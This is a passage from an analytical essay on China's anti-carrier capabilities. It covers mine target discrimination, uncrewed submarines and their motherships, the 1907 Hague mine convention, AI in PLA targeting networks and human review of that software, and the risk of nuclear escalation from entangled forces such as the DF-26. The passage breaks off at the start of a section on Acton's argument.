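Mines reliably delay an opponent. A 2004 article in the Chinese navy's newspaper noted that clearing Iraq's mines after the Gulf War had taken over half a year, and added that "China is not Iraq".

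Ordinary seabed mines pose little threat to a carrier in the open Pacific because they work only in water up to about 200 metres deep. The danger is greater when the carrier leaves port or passes through a strait. China has bought Russian mines that reportedly work in water 2,000 metres deep by releasing a torpedo, but their main targets are submarines.

### What a mine can and cannot detect

The simplest mines explode when a ship hits them. Influence mines react to a ship's signature. Its steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, its engines and propellers make noise, and its movement changes the water pressure beneath it. A mine may need to detect several of these effects in the right order before it explodes, which makes it much harder for a minesweeper to set off with a fake signal. According to the study's inventory, one Chinese mine, the EM-54, selects its target, "e.g., aircraft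 carrier of proper tonnage".

A ship's signature roughly indicates its size and machinery, but not its nationality, its cargo or whether its government has just signed a ceasefire. Like a missile's seeker, a mine may mistake a large tanker for a carrier, and it may be unable to tell an enemy destroyer from a neutral one of the same class. According to the study, one early Chinese drifting mine could not distinguish friendly ships from enemy ones.

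The risk that a mine will attack the wrong ship also grows the longer it stays active. Suppose 20 merchant ships a day pass close enough for a mine to detect, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting it off by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance that the mine has attacked a merchant ship is about 13% after a week (1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰) and 86% after 100 days. A missile with equally good sensors would have a much lower risk, because it would examine perhaps a few dozen ships, once.

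Some of China's older seabed mines can reportedly lie dormant for up to 250 days, let up to 15 ships pass before exploding, and operate for up to 500 days before destroying themselves.

Erickson and colleagues describe mines that people can switch off with coded sound signals to let friendly ships through, and then switch on again. This suits a minefield outside a navy's own harbour, where it can get a transmitter close to the mines. It would be harder to do outside an enemy's harbour.

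### The uncrewed submarines and their motherships

Unlike a mine, which depends on ships coming near it, an uncrewed submarine can go to them. It could also carry mines into dangerous waters without risking a crew. China showed two types, the AJX-002 and the HSU-100, at its 2025 parade in Beijing. Sutton (2026), in *China's Innovative new Uncrewed Submarine Mothership*, puts them at up to 20 metres long, small enough to move by road.

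China has not announced its larger uncrewed submarines. Analysts have identified two types in tests at Hainan, about 35 and 45 metres long, which would make them several times the size of the US Navy's Orca. *China's New Giant Submarine Drone Mothership* (Sutton, 2026) reported on 15 September 2026 that a Shanghai shipyard was building what is probably the world's first mothership for such craft. A second, smaller ship, built by Guangzhou Shipyard International, appeared in October, according to *Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges* (Rogoway, 2026).

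Nearly everything known about these ships comes from images. Sutton (2026), in *Second Chinese Uncrewed Submarine Mothership*, supplies most of the measurements below.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The ships are about 205 and 180 metres long | Measured |
| A slot in the stern, about 58 by 7 metres, is open to the sea below | Measured |
| The ships carry uncrewed submarines | Inferred from the slot, a lifting cradle and a large hangar |
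| Each can carry about four | Inferred from the size of the ship and of the known craft |
| The submarines are armed | Sutton's judgement ("likely") |
| They might operate off the American west coast | Speculation about their use |

The third claim is probably right. A slot of that size suits a 45-metre submersible, and China is testing one. ChinaTechNews' *China's Potential Mothership for Underwater Drones Sparks Speculation* (2026) reports that a second analyst, who studied the same pictures, thought the cradle beside the first ship would fit through its stern opening. Sutton thinks the hangar makes a civilian purpose implausible. Honrada (2026) is more cautious in *China pairs undersea drone mothership with multidomain war vision*, noting that the Chinese military has not commented and that nobody has fully ruled out research use.

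The claims about weapons are much weaker, because a picture of a hull from above doesn't show whether it holds torpedoes, mines or only sensors, let alone how autonomous the submarine is. Two motherships could carry about eight of these submarines, but the reports describe only two prototypes, so China's navy either expects to build many more or has other uses for the ships.

### Why a submerged vehicle is out of contact

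Salt water conducts electricity and so absorbs radio waves. A signal's strength falls by a factor of about 2.7 over each "skin depth", δ = 1/√(π*f*μσ), where *f* is the frequency, σ is the conductivity of seawater (about 4 siemens per metre) and μ is a magnetic constant. Lower frequencies reach deeper:

| Frequency | Skin depth | Strength left 20 metres down |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MHz (roughly FM radio) | 2.5 cm | Effectively none |
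| 10 kHz (very low frequency) | 2.5 m | About 1/2,800 |
| 76 Hz (extremely low frequency) | 29 m | About half |

The radio frequencies that reach a submerged submarine carry very little data and need huge transmitters on land. A submerged vehicle can receive a short order this way, but it cannot send back a picture of a ship to get approval for an attack. Sound travels far in water, but a message takes about 17 minutes each way over 1,500 km, and an enemy can hear it.

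The missile designers wanted autonomy because an enemy may jam the communications link and because people cannot assign targets to a salvo fast enough. Under water, the link is unavailable even without jamming.

Crewed submarines have always had this problem, and navies dealt with it by giving captains wide authority. On an uncrewed submarine, either the software has that authority or the vessel must contact a person before it can attack. The PLA may be uncomfortable with this choice. The 2009 study cites a Chinese analysis that called for a shore command post to guide minelaying submarines for their entire course.

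The vehicle can, however, come up and raise an antenna to communicate. Suppose it can attack anything within 20 km, and a carrier passes directly overhead at 25 knots. The carrier stays within range for about 52 minutes, which is enough time to send a picture by satellite and get an answer, but its escorts may detect the antenna or the transmission.

So in an attack on a ship, autonomy mainly helps the vehicle stay hidden. A government that wanted a human to make the decision could arrange that if it accepted losing more vehicles, which should be easier when they carry no sailors.

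### Weapons that outlast the war

The Strait of Hormuz was a test of mine warfare in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran began laying mines in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* reports that small boats laid mines in the dark without mapping their locations, and that some of the mines then drifted. Iran laid more in April, during a shaky ceasefire, according to Axios' *Iran deploys more mines in the Strait of Hormuz, sources say* (2026).

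Washington and Tehran announced a preliminary peace deal on 14 June. The next day, *Scouring the Strait of Hormuz for mines could take weeks* (Saul, 2026) reported that checking for mines could take another 40 to 50 days. American forces had begun preparing to clear the Strait of Hormuz on 11 April, but their commander did not announce that the main shipping lanes were clear until 27 August. *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) adds that maritime authorities were still warning of drifting or uncharted mines that day. American forces had helped only 37 ships through over two days, compared with about 138 transits a day in 2025.

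There may have been very few mines. Sputnik's *Only 11 Out of 200 Mine-Like Objects Found in Hormuz* (2026) relays an Axios report in which American officials said that only 11 of more than 200 suspicious objects were mines. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in embarrassing the United States, but the figure is plausible, since clutter on the seabed has slowed earlier clearances. Attacks on merchant ships also kept traffic away, so the mines don't explain all of the delay. Still, crews had to check every object, and an agreement could not disarm the mines.

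An uncrewed submarine could be easier to call off than a mine, because it can receive a recall order and go home, but only if it is listening. If it checks for orders every 12 hours, a ceasefire reaches it six hours late on average and 12 at worst, provided it doesn't miss a broadcast. Even crewed submarines have failed to stop on time. On 5 May 1945 the German submarine *U-853* torpedoed an American collier off Rhode Island hours after an order to stop attacking had taken effect, possibly because it never received the order.

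Designers must also choose what the vehicle does when it receives no signal. If its permission to attack expires without a fresh order, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the broadcasts or destroying the transmitter. If the permission continues, the vehicle may sink a ship in peacetime. A navy preparing for a hard war has a strong incentive to let the permission continue, and outsiders would have no way to check which option it had chosen.

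Underwater attacks are also hard to attribute. American officials blamed Iran for laying mines, but Iran's deputy foreign minister denied it. Off Taiwan, the captain of a damaged carrier might not know whether the cause was a mine, a crewed submarine or an uncrewed one, or whether anybody in Beijing had ordered the attack. An uncrewed submarine leaves no crew to capture and question. If a software error led it to attack the wrong ship, China might truthfully call the attack an accident, but this would be hard to prove because the vehicle's usefulness depends on secrecy. If China were not believed, the result would be accidental escalation.

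### The rule of 1907

Governments tried to regulate automatic sea mines long before computers. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907* (1907), the use of mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 prompted the rules. According to the preamble of the *Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), it was impossible to forbid such mines, and states could only "restrict and regulate" them.

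The convention's central rule, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. States must also take precautions for peaceful shipping, announce danger zones when military needs allow, and remove their mines after the war.

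China joined the *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* in 1917, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. Its commitment to the rules seems weak. Erickson and colleagues quote a Chinese legal handbook's claim that violations in the Second World War had seriously undermined them, and report that China has produced drifting mines in large numbers. Some Chinese sources say that China stopped developing drifting mines because they are hard to control, the same objection the diplomats had in 1907.

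Read strictly, the convention doesn't cover modern influence mines, let alone uncrewed submarines. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a law article, says that the treaty applies only to automatic contact mines and has never strictly applied in any war, but concludes that it has influenced customary law. That leaves open whether the treaty's principles would work for a vehicle that moves and searches.

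The effect of the one-hour rule depends on what "control" means. If it means being able to send orders, a submarine that dives out of contact would have to disarm itself within the hour, making it useless for an ambush. If it means only that the vehicle is following its program, operators lose control only when something breaks, so the rule restricts very little. A workable rule would end permission to attack after a fixed time without contact. One hour is probably too short for any navy to accept, but 500 days is far too long.

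Announcing a danger zone works even less well for uncrewed submarines. A captain can mark the edges of a minefield on a chart, but a vehicle moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within 1,200 nautical miles after ten days, and a warning covering that much ocean would be useless. The duty to remove weapons after a war is easier to apply, since an uncrewed submarine can record where it has been and return to port if its software is working and it receives the order.

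## AI in China's targeting networks

A missile or uncrewed submarine that can find a carrier by itself still needs someone to send it to roughly the right place. Satellites, aircraft, ships and drones search for the target, and staff interpret what they detect. PLA writers now give this network at least as much attention as the weapons, and they want AI to do much of the staff's work.

### From special weapons to whole systems

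Chinese doctrine treats war as a contest between two systems, each with its own sensors, communications, headquarters, weapons and supplies. In English this is usually called "system confrontation". One side wins by stopping the other's system from working, which may not require sinking many ships. The 1996 advice to hit weak links and bypass strong ones was an early version of the idea.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes two concepts that build on the "assassin's mace". "System destruction warfare" means paralysing an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command systems, and the Pentagon thinks it is probably the PLA's main theory of how to fight. "Multi-domain precision warfare" adds AI, which is supposed to help find the enemy's weak points for forces to strike.

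"Intelligentized" warfare is the PLA's term for war in which AI is critical to military power. It follows "mechanized" warfare, which depends on machinery, and "informatized" warfare, which depends on networks and data. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the Party Congress to speed up "military intelligentization". By September 2025, an author in the PLA's newspaper was calling future air warfare "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized", in a translation quoted by The Washington Times (2026). (The Washington Times calls the article an internal report, which is an odd description of something printed in a newspaper.)

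Elsa Kania did much of the early English-language work on this subject. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017) reported that some PLA thinkers expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, when people could no longer keep up with the speed of combat decisions. Kania thought then that the PLA might be less reluctant than others to take humans out of the loop. Three years later, Kania found no clear evidence of such a difference, and no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded an "AI weapon" as the PLA itself defines the term. A 2011 PLA dictionary defines AI weapons as those that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. It lists data collection and decision aids among their usual parts, so the definition describes something close to a network.

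Researchers have since turned to purchasing records, which are better evidence than essays because they show what the PLA is trying to buy. *Harnessed Lightning*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analysed 343 AI-related contracts from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records published in 2020. Probasco and colleagues, also at CSET, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. The figures show that AI had moved from theory into routine purchasing. They do not measure growth, because one counts contracts and the other counts requests, and the newer study's definition of "AI-related" includes virtual reality and smart manufacturing.

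### Is AI the new assassin's mace?

In 2023 the South China Morning Post's *When China’s military lagged behind US, it pursued an ‘assassin’s mace’ tactic* reported that the PLA was moving from individual assassin's maces towards versatile, AI-equipped forces. Hu Jintao, Xi Jinping's predecessor, rarely mentioned the concept. Xi last called for military assassin's maces in 2014 and later used the phrase about supply chains and civilian technology. Song Zhongping, a retired PLA instructor, told the newspaper that China had relied on such weapons when its equipment was immature but now focused on the whole system, including logistics and industry.

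Speeches are good evidence about vocabulary, but China has since fielded the DF-27 and displayed the YJ-20, and both fit the old description of an assassin's mace well. Sam Bresnick, one of the three CSET researchers, told the same newspaper that AI so far amounted to "little sprinklings" in various systems, while the carrier-killing missiles and mines were "ready to go". The change in thinking also dates back to at least 2002, when Yang Zhibo's definition of a *shashoujian* already required a combined system.

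Kania, by contrast, expected in 2017 that "trump card" thinking would persist in the PLA's approach to AI, for instance in swarms that saturate a carrier's defences. Gao's 2026 swarm proposal fits that prediction, as does CSET's finding that many of the PLA's requests are directed at American strengths, especially ships, submarines and satellites. But Kania also observed that China no longer considered itself technologically inferior in AI, which weakens the original reason for wanting an assassin's mace.

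The newspaper seems right that the PLA now talks about systems, and Kania seems right that the PLA still wants a decisive answer to American carriers. The two claims are compatible, since a DF-26 is of little use against a moving ship without a network to find it.

### What can watch a carrier today

The US Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 510 Chinese satellites capable of surveillance, with optical, multispectral, radar and radio-frequency sensors. SatNews' *DoD Report* (2025) gave the same figure in December 2025, so either the fleet barely grew in half a year or American agencies are repeating an old number. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by 林, says that China's growth has slowed. 林 also summarises an October 2026 report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which says that the fleet has tripled since 2018 and that the PLA can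 also use data from nominally civilian satellites.

Five hundred satellites cannot provide constant surveillance. Spread evenly over the earth's 510 million km², there would be about one for every million square kilometres, a square 1,000 km on each side. Ordinary cameras work poorly at night or through cloud. Radio receivers find only ships that transmit, and a carrier can stay silent for a while. Radar works in the dark and through cloud, but only some of the satellites carry it. Aircraft, ships and drones therefore have to fill the gaps.

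MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, has given the best public demonstration of combining different sources. To Vima reports that the company posted satellite images and maps purporting to show the carriers *Gerald R. Ford* and *Abraham Lincoln* before and during the 2026 Iran war. In one case, according to FlightGlobal, the company tracked an American patrol aircraft from Bahrain to the part of the Arabian Sea where the *Lincoln* was operating, and inferred that the aircraft was protecting the carrier.

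Using an aircraft's position to narrow the search for a ship is clever, but it would be much harder in a war over Taiwan, when the patrol aircraft would not broadcast its position and the carrier would be trying to hide. MizarVision also claims to have tracked American preparations for the operation against Venezuela's president "months in advance", but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the company discloses neither its data sources nor its clients. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the work AI did, or whether the PLA receives the results any sooner than the public.

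### What the software is supposed to do

The most basic job is detection. A program searches an image for shapes that could be ships, estimates their size and type, and passes the interesting ones to a person or another program. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for programs that do this with photographs, radar images and video.

The next job is joining tracks, or deciding whether two reports describe the same ship. If a satellite detects a large vessel at noon and a drone detects one 40 km away an hour later, a program can compare their sizes, courses and possible speeds. The PLA has asked for "automatic correlation of multi-source intelligence based on target location". It has also asked for models of normal shipping, based on the identity signals that merchant ships broadcast, which would help rule those ships out.

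Software can then rank the targets and propose a weapon for each. Ten launchers can be assigned to six ships in about 60 million ways (6¹⁰), far more than a staff could compare, although a staff needs only a good assignment, not the best one. The PLA's interest in using software this way is less well documented. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking targets. A few other requests suggested an interest in directing weapons, including one for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

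All of these are requests, and many will have led to nothing. None are for major weapons systems, and most have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for experiments. The documents are no longer online and CSET does not cite them individually, so other researchers cannot easily check its quotations. Classified projects are missing, so the PLA may have better systems than the requests suggest.

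### The official picture, and one drone

Chinese state television showed the network in use in August 2026. *PLA documentary debuts H-6N bomber carrying single large missile* (Liang, 2026) describes an exercise against a formation of large ships southeast of China. Another state outlet said the exercise was practice for striking carriers. Four drones were already in the air, ten minutes from the area, and more took off. Staff sent targeting data to the ships, aircraft and missile units that would attack, and kept updating it. The narration described China's warships as intelligence terminals, communication relays and "firepower nodes".

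The film shows how the PLA wants to fight, but viewers can learn little from an edited documentary about how long each step took or whether the drones found the ships without help. The film also credits success to "joint operations personnel", and Liang's account does not mention AI.

The GJ-21 stealth drone is an example of an uncrewed node. According to Xinhua's *China's first shipborne stealth reconnaissance-strike integrated drone completes first takeoff, landing* (2026), it recently took off from and landed on the *Sichuan*, China's first Type 076 amphibious assault ship. The drone weighs more than ten tonnes at takeoff, so it needs the ship's electromagnetic catapult. MarineLink's *Chinese Stealth Drone Successfully Takes Off, Lands on Amphibious Assault Ship* (2026) attributes the news to Xinhua, so it is not independent confirmation.

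*China's GJ-21, world's first operational large armed reconnaissance stealth UAV* (Guo and Liu, 2026) quotes Song Zhongping's judgement that the *Sichuan* has now achieved "basic combat capability" as a drone carrier. One reported takeoff and landing is weak evidence for that, and Song adds that tests with other drones will continue. The announcement also includes no information on how the drone would choose targets, and the ship's fully automated landing system is a navigation function.

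The GJ-21 can both find a ship and attack it. It could stay near a carrier group and send back fresh positions, which would shrink the area a missile has to search. If jamming cut its link, it would still have a sensor and weapons, and its designers would have to decide whether it may use them on its own. Unlike a missile, it could return to base, so if the PLA kept a person in charge, it would miss a chance to attack but keep the aircraft.

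### The warnings of December 2026

At the Reagan National Defense Forum in early December 2026, Senator Mike Rounds said that China was building its own version of the Joint Fires Network, an American project to connect sensors and weapons. Trevithick, whose outlet attended, quotes him as saying that the integration of AI and quantum computing had happened in the past year "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". He also warned that the two countries were getting "really close to the point where war could happen a lot more quickly".

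Rounds sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees and may well have seen secret evidence, but he names no Chinese system, test or exercise in the remarks that Trevithick quotes. He presented his point as a follow-up to one by Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, but Paparo had been talking about a Chinese test of an anti-missile weapon in space.

Horacio Rozanski, the head of the defence contractor Booz Allen, told the same panel that a military adding AI to its firing networks would use advanced Nvidia chips. His statement concerns what the chips can do and does not show that the PLA has installed them. It has some support from CSET, which found evidence that the PLA is seeking American-designed chips and argued for restricting them in *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026).

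The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Final Frontier* (2025) linked China's satellites to "precision targeting". In September 2026 General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces must assume that autonomous systems will hunt them and that an enemy will jam their signals and follow their movements "in real time". *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* (Harper, 2026) reports this as a planning assumption, and commanders sensibly plan for an enemy somewhat more capable than the evidence shows.

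Many of these people have something to gain. Booz Allen specialises in AI, and Rounds's committee helps set the defence budget. In TWZ's *China's Growing Armada Of Spy Satellites* (2026), a Space Force general cites Chinese surveillance as a reason to develop the ability to attack in space. *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026) gives China's reply, which is that Washington exaggerates the threat to justify its own build-up. Song Zhongping is again the expert making this argument. He now comments in a third of these stories, which suggests that few Chinese voices are available on the subject.

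Washington has a stake in its claims about China's satellites, but it may still be right. Independent observers track satellites, so it could not invent hundreds of them for long without being found out. Claims about how fast AI is connecting those satellites to missiles are much harder to check, and the public evidence does not yet support a claim as strong as Rounds's.

### More data than a staff can read

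Autonomy in missiles and uncrewed submarines solved a problem that arose after launch, when a link failed or people were too slow. In a targeting network, the problem arises before anyone fires, because the sensors produce more data than staff can process while it is still useful.

A carrier's position is soon out of date, so satellite images have to be searched quickly. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the PLA wants to watch 5 million km² of the western Pacific and each image covers 10,000 km². One complete look takes 500 images, or about 42 hours of work if an analyst needs five minutes for each. With a new look every hour, 42 analysts on duty could keep up, and China could easily hire them. Searching all 500 images within ten minutes would take 250 analysts on duty day and night.

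Analysts then have to match each ship from one set of images to the next. If the area holds 2,000 large ships, there is one for every 2,500 km². A ship capable of 30 knots could be anywhere in a circle of 9,700 km² after an hour, and that circle would contain about four other ships. Each ship therefore has roughly five possible matches in the next set of images, which gives analysts 10,000 matches to check every hour. At 30 seconds each, that adds another 83 hours of work. Taking images every half hour would cut the possible matches to about two per ship, but it would also double the number of images.

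In peacetime, the identity signals from merchant ships would remove most of the work of identifying ships, and fairly simple programs can do much of the rest. None of this work requires a machine to decide whether to attack, but by the time an officer sees a target, software has already discarded nearly everything else the officer might have considered.

### Approval without a chance to refuse

Suppose the network proposes 60 targets an hour to one officer, who has a minute to check each, and 95% of them are correct. The screen shows a picture, the word "carrier" or "destroyer", and a confidence score, all from the system being checked. With no other information, an officer who rejects a target on a hunch will reject a correct one 19 times out of 20. Approving everything becomes the sensible policy, so the human review adds a minute's delay without catching any of the three errors.

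The same officer might catch most of the errors if given 15 minutes and a report from a separate source for each target, but could then review only four targets an hour. A commander who adopted the system for its speed is unlikely to accept that pace.

A strike on a carrier is a rarer and far more serious decision, and a senior officer would surely give it more than a minute. But the ship keeps moving while the missile flies, so even a careful commander has a strong reason to decide within minutes of the sighting. Senior officers also see less of the raw data than analysts do, so they may have the authority to refuse but no particular reason to. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a missile fired this way at a ship the officer had approved would count as semi-autonomous, however little the officer knew.

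The problem of officers missing errors in AI recommendations may be worse in the PLA. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, and The Decoder summarises an essay arguing that China's leaders do not trust their own chain of command. If the PLA adopts the software because it doubts its officers' judgement, it will still depend on those officers to notice when the software is wrong. How PLA officers treat such recommendations in practice is not publicly known. The United States has a similar problem with its Maven system.

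### When the data are false

An opponent will also feed the network false information, and combining sources can make this worse. Suppose one of 40 large ships is a carrier, so the odds that any given ship is the carrier are 1 to 39. A radar image of one ship multiplies those odds by 20, and the pattern of aircraft around it multiplies them by 20 again. A program that treats the two clues as independent gets odds of 400 to 39 and reports a 91% chance that this ship is the carrier. If the Americans staged the flights to mislead the network, the second clue is worthless and the real chance is at most 34%, but the officer using the program still sees 91%.

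Models of normal shipping have a related weakness, because war changes how ships behave. When ships stop broadcasting their identities and take unusual routes to avoid the fighting, nearly all of them look suspicious. Kania also warned that an enemy could manipulate a weapon that keeps learning in the field.

CSET advises the United States to invest in deception, which is good advice for protecting carriers. But disguising a carrier as a freighter, or a freighter as a carrier, also makes a missile more likely to hit a freighter. The advice therefore conflicts somewhat with CSET's separate recommendation for talks with China on using decision aids responsibly, to reduce the risk of miscalculation.

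### The PLA's own doubts

Chinese leaders have political reasons to be cautious. Kania wrote in 2020 that they had always valued centralised control of the military and might be unwilling to hand it to individual officers, let alone machines, for fear of losing the Party's "absolute command". A network could strengthen that control by letting commanders in Beijing see and direct much more themselves. However, they would then depend on the engineers and data that produce what they see, and the political officers who check soldiers' loyalty in missile brigades cannot check a neural network in the same way.

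Kania found a small number of Chinese experts and military scientists writing about the safety of autonomous weapons, but no public PLA policy on testing them and no equivalent of the Pentagon's directive. Some exported Chinese armed drones had crashed. In 2024 Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare and found that defence experts worried about scarce military data and about systems they could not fully trust.

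The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own to train or test such systems on. Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026) argues that PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut around that inexperience, and that this may hide problems in training and in getting the services to work together. This seems the most useful reason to doubt the network as a whole. Sensors that belong to different services can share data only if those services agree to it, which better image recognition does not ensure.

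### Whether better information prevents mistakes

These networks may well make wrong attacks rarer. A missile searching among 40 ships makes far fewer mistakes if earlier tracking has ruled most of them out, and a network that follows ships continuously provides that tracking. A commander who expects to find the carrier again tomorrow can also wait, rather than fire now for fear of losing it.

The benefit depends on the network surviving. Both sides would try to blind each other's satellites early in a war, and a staff used to complete information may perform badly with only part of it. The network could also increase the total number of errors while lowering the error rate, because it makes more strikes possible. If the error rate falls from 10% to 2% but the number of strikes rises from ten to 100, the expected number of wrong attacks rises from one to two.

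Much depends on how a military uses the time that the software saves. Trevithick describes the goal of a kill web as getting through every step faster than the opponent, and the PLA requests that CSET studied are mostly meant to speed up decisions. A military could instead use the time to check the result. If a program finds the carrier in one minute instead of 30, the staff could spend the other 29 looking for evidence that it is wrong.

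## Strikes on command posts and the risk of nuclear escalation

Chinese planners hope to paralyse American forces by attacking their headquarters, sensors and communications, and American planners intend to do the same to Chinese forces, including the network that directs strikes on carriers. Some of these command nodes also serve nuclear forces. If one side attacks them only to win a conventional battle, the other may take the attack as an attempt to disable its nuclear forces.

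### What a headquarters is worth

Destroying one headquarters can leave dozens of intact launchers without targets, at least until another headquarters takes over. In a 2018 essay, reprinted by Al Majalla as *Beijing’s Nuclear Option*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge writes that the United States usually strikes deep into enemy territory and quickly destroys the most important military assets. Blinding the enemy is a standard part of this method. The Pentagon developed it against Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya and Serbia, none of which had nuclear weapons.

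James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, writes in *For Better or for Worse* (2019) that China, Russia and the United States are all developing doctrines for conventional war that include attacks on command systems, some of which also serve nuclear forces.

A force that loses its headquarters can usually still shoot, but its units fire at different times and at outdated target positions. This matters most for a saturation attack, which depends on the weapons arriving together. The force's leaders also understand less of what is happening. They may know that a base has stopped answering but not whether a bomb, a computer attack or a power cut is responsible, and the report that would correct a wrong guess may never arrive.

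A ceasefire needs a leader with the authority to agree to it and a way of telling the troops. If 40 units are still fighting and each has a 95% chance of receiving the order to stop within a day, the chance that all 40 receive it is about 13% (0.95⁴⁰). On average, two would not receive it and would keep fighting. The enemy may take their fire as proof that the offer was a trick.

### The DF-26 and its two warheads

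The Carnegie Endowment uses the term "entanglement" when nuclear and conventional forces share bases or equipment, and also when conventional weapons threaten nuclear weapons or their command systems. The standard example of sharing is China's DF-26 missile, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

Analysts used to disagree about how crews operate the DF-26. Pollack and LaFoy point out in *China's DF-26* that the missile has no separate public designations for nuclear and conventional versions, unlike other Chinese missile families, and they examine evidence that crews can swap its warheads. The Washington Times reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency has since published a picture of the missile with a hinged door for loading either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, a feature it calls unique among China's nuclear-capable systems.

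In a Chinese television report cited by The Diplomat (2020), political commissar Zhou Lusheng described his unit as "a nuclear-conventional dual-use brigade" whose mission includes nuclear and conventional operations and deterrence. Its missile was presumably the DF-26. The Diplomat considers the ambiguity over warheads an advantage, since an enemy who fears hitting a nuclear missile may leave the conventional ones alone. A missile force may also simply find it convenient to train crews on one type of launch vehicle.

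American pilots hunting DF-26s would therefore have trouble avoiding the nuclear ones. Suppose one launcher in five carries a nuclear warhead and the pilots can't tell which. If they destroy ten launchers at random, the chance of destroying at least one nuclear missile is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only one in 20 is nuclear, the chance is still 40%, and it rises to 79% if they destroy 30. These shares are invented, but a long campaign against the launchers would probably hit a nuclear one unless very few carried nuclear warheads.

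The United States would also face ambiguity if China launched a DF-26 towards Guam. American satellites can detect the missile's heat but not whether its warhead is nuclear. A nuclear attack would be plausible, because the Pentagon judges the DF-26 well suited to delivering a small nuclear warhead (Erickson, 2025, *The Pentagon's New China Report*).

The Carnegie Endowment separates the danger of misreading a missile in flight from the danger before launch. A missile misread in flight can start a nuclear exchange only if the target country can respond before it lands, which in Carnegie's account only the United States and Russia can do. But the United States would have little reason to rush its response to a DF-26 aimed at Guam. The missile cannot reach the nuclear forces on the American mainland, so the United States could wait 20 minutes to see whether the warhead was nuclear and still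 be able to retaliate.

The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) judges that China is probably adopting "early warning counterstrike", which means launching its own missiles after detecting an attack but before the warheads arrive. Erickson cites the Pentagon's estimate that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. A 30-minute flight would leave Chinese leaders up to 26 minutes to decide whether to launch. An American conventional missile launched from much closer would leave them far less time, and they too would have to guess whether it was nuclear.

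### Talmadge's argument

*Would China Go Nuclear?* (Talmadge 2017) makes the best-known case that a conventional war could push China into using nuclear weapons. Its argument has five premises.

1. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would attack the Chinese submarines, missile units, air defences and communications that threatened its forces.
2. China's nuclear forces depend on some of the same things.
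3. The campaign would therefore damage or endanger part of the nuclear force, whatever Washington intended.
4. Chinese leaders, short of reliable information, might conclude that the Americans were trying to disarm them or preparing a nuclear attack.
5. They might then see a limited nuclear strike as their least bad option.

Talmadge's essay supplies the details for the second and third premises.

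| What American forces would attack | Why | What China's nuclear force could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Attack submarines | They can blockade Taiwan and sink ships | Escorts for the submarines that carry nuclear missiles |
| Shore transmitters | They direct the attack submarines | Contact with the nuclear-armed submarines |
| Conventional missile units | They fire at Taiwan and American bases | Shared headquarters, supplies and perhaps communications, plus some nuclear missiles |
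| Coastal air defences | They keep American aircraft out | Protection from air attack |

An American crew could also sink a submarine carrying nuclear missiles by mistake. Identifying a submarine by sound is difficult in a strait full of ships, and a crew that has already lost friends may fire before it is sure of its target. China had only four submarines with nuclear missiles when Talmadge wrote, so two mistakes would have destroyed half of them.

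The fourth premise is about what leaders believe, and the main evidence on it is China's 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards in March, expecting a limited clash. Moscow then made veiled nuclear threats it did not intend to carry out. Chinese leaders first dismissed the threats, then became convinced on three occasions that an attack was imminent, and once suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators was carrying nuclear weapons. China put its small nuclear force on alert.

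In *Article Review 85*, Leveringhaus (2017) praises the reviewed article's military analysis but finds its treatment of beliefs thin. The article says that perceptions matter most, yet it relies on Chinese strategists and former officers, whose views may not be those of Xi Jinping. Leveringhaus also doubts that the 1969 case applies today. China was then in the Cultural Revolution and had been testing nuclear weapons for only five years, so a test that year need not have been a signal to Moscow. These are good reasons to treat 1969 as evidence that frightened leaders can misread threats, but not as a forecast of what their successors would do.

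The argument is also more moderate than its title suggests. Talmadge concluded that even an intense conventional campaign was unlikely to physically threaten China's intercontinental missiles, because they are based far inland and have backup communications. China has built many more of these missiles since. By the Pentagon's count, it had over 600 warheads in 2024 and has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 silos. A larger nuclear force should make China's leaders less afraid of losing all of it, which weakens the fifth premise. But it doesn't resolve the ambiguity of the DF-26, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

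### Acton's argument

Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, examines the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders, mainly American ones.

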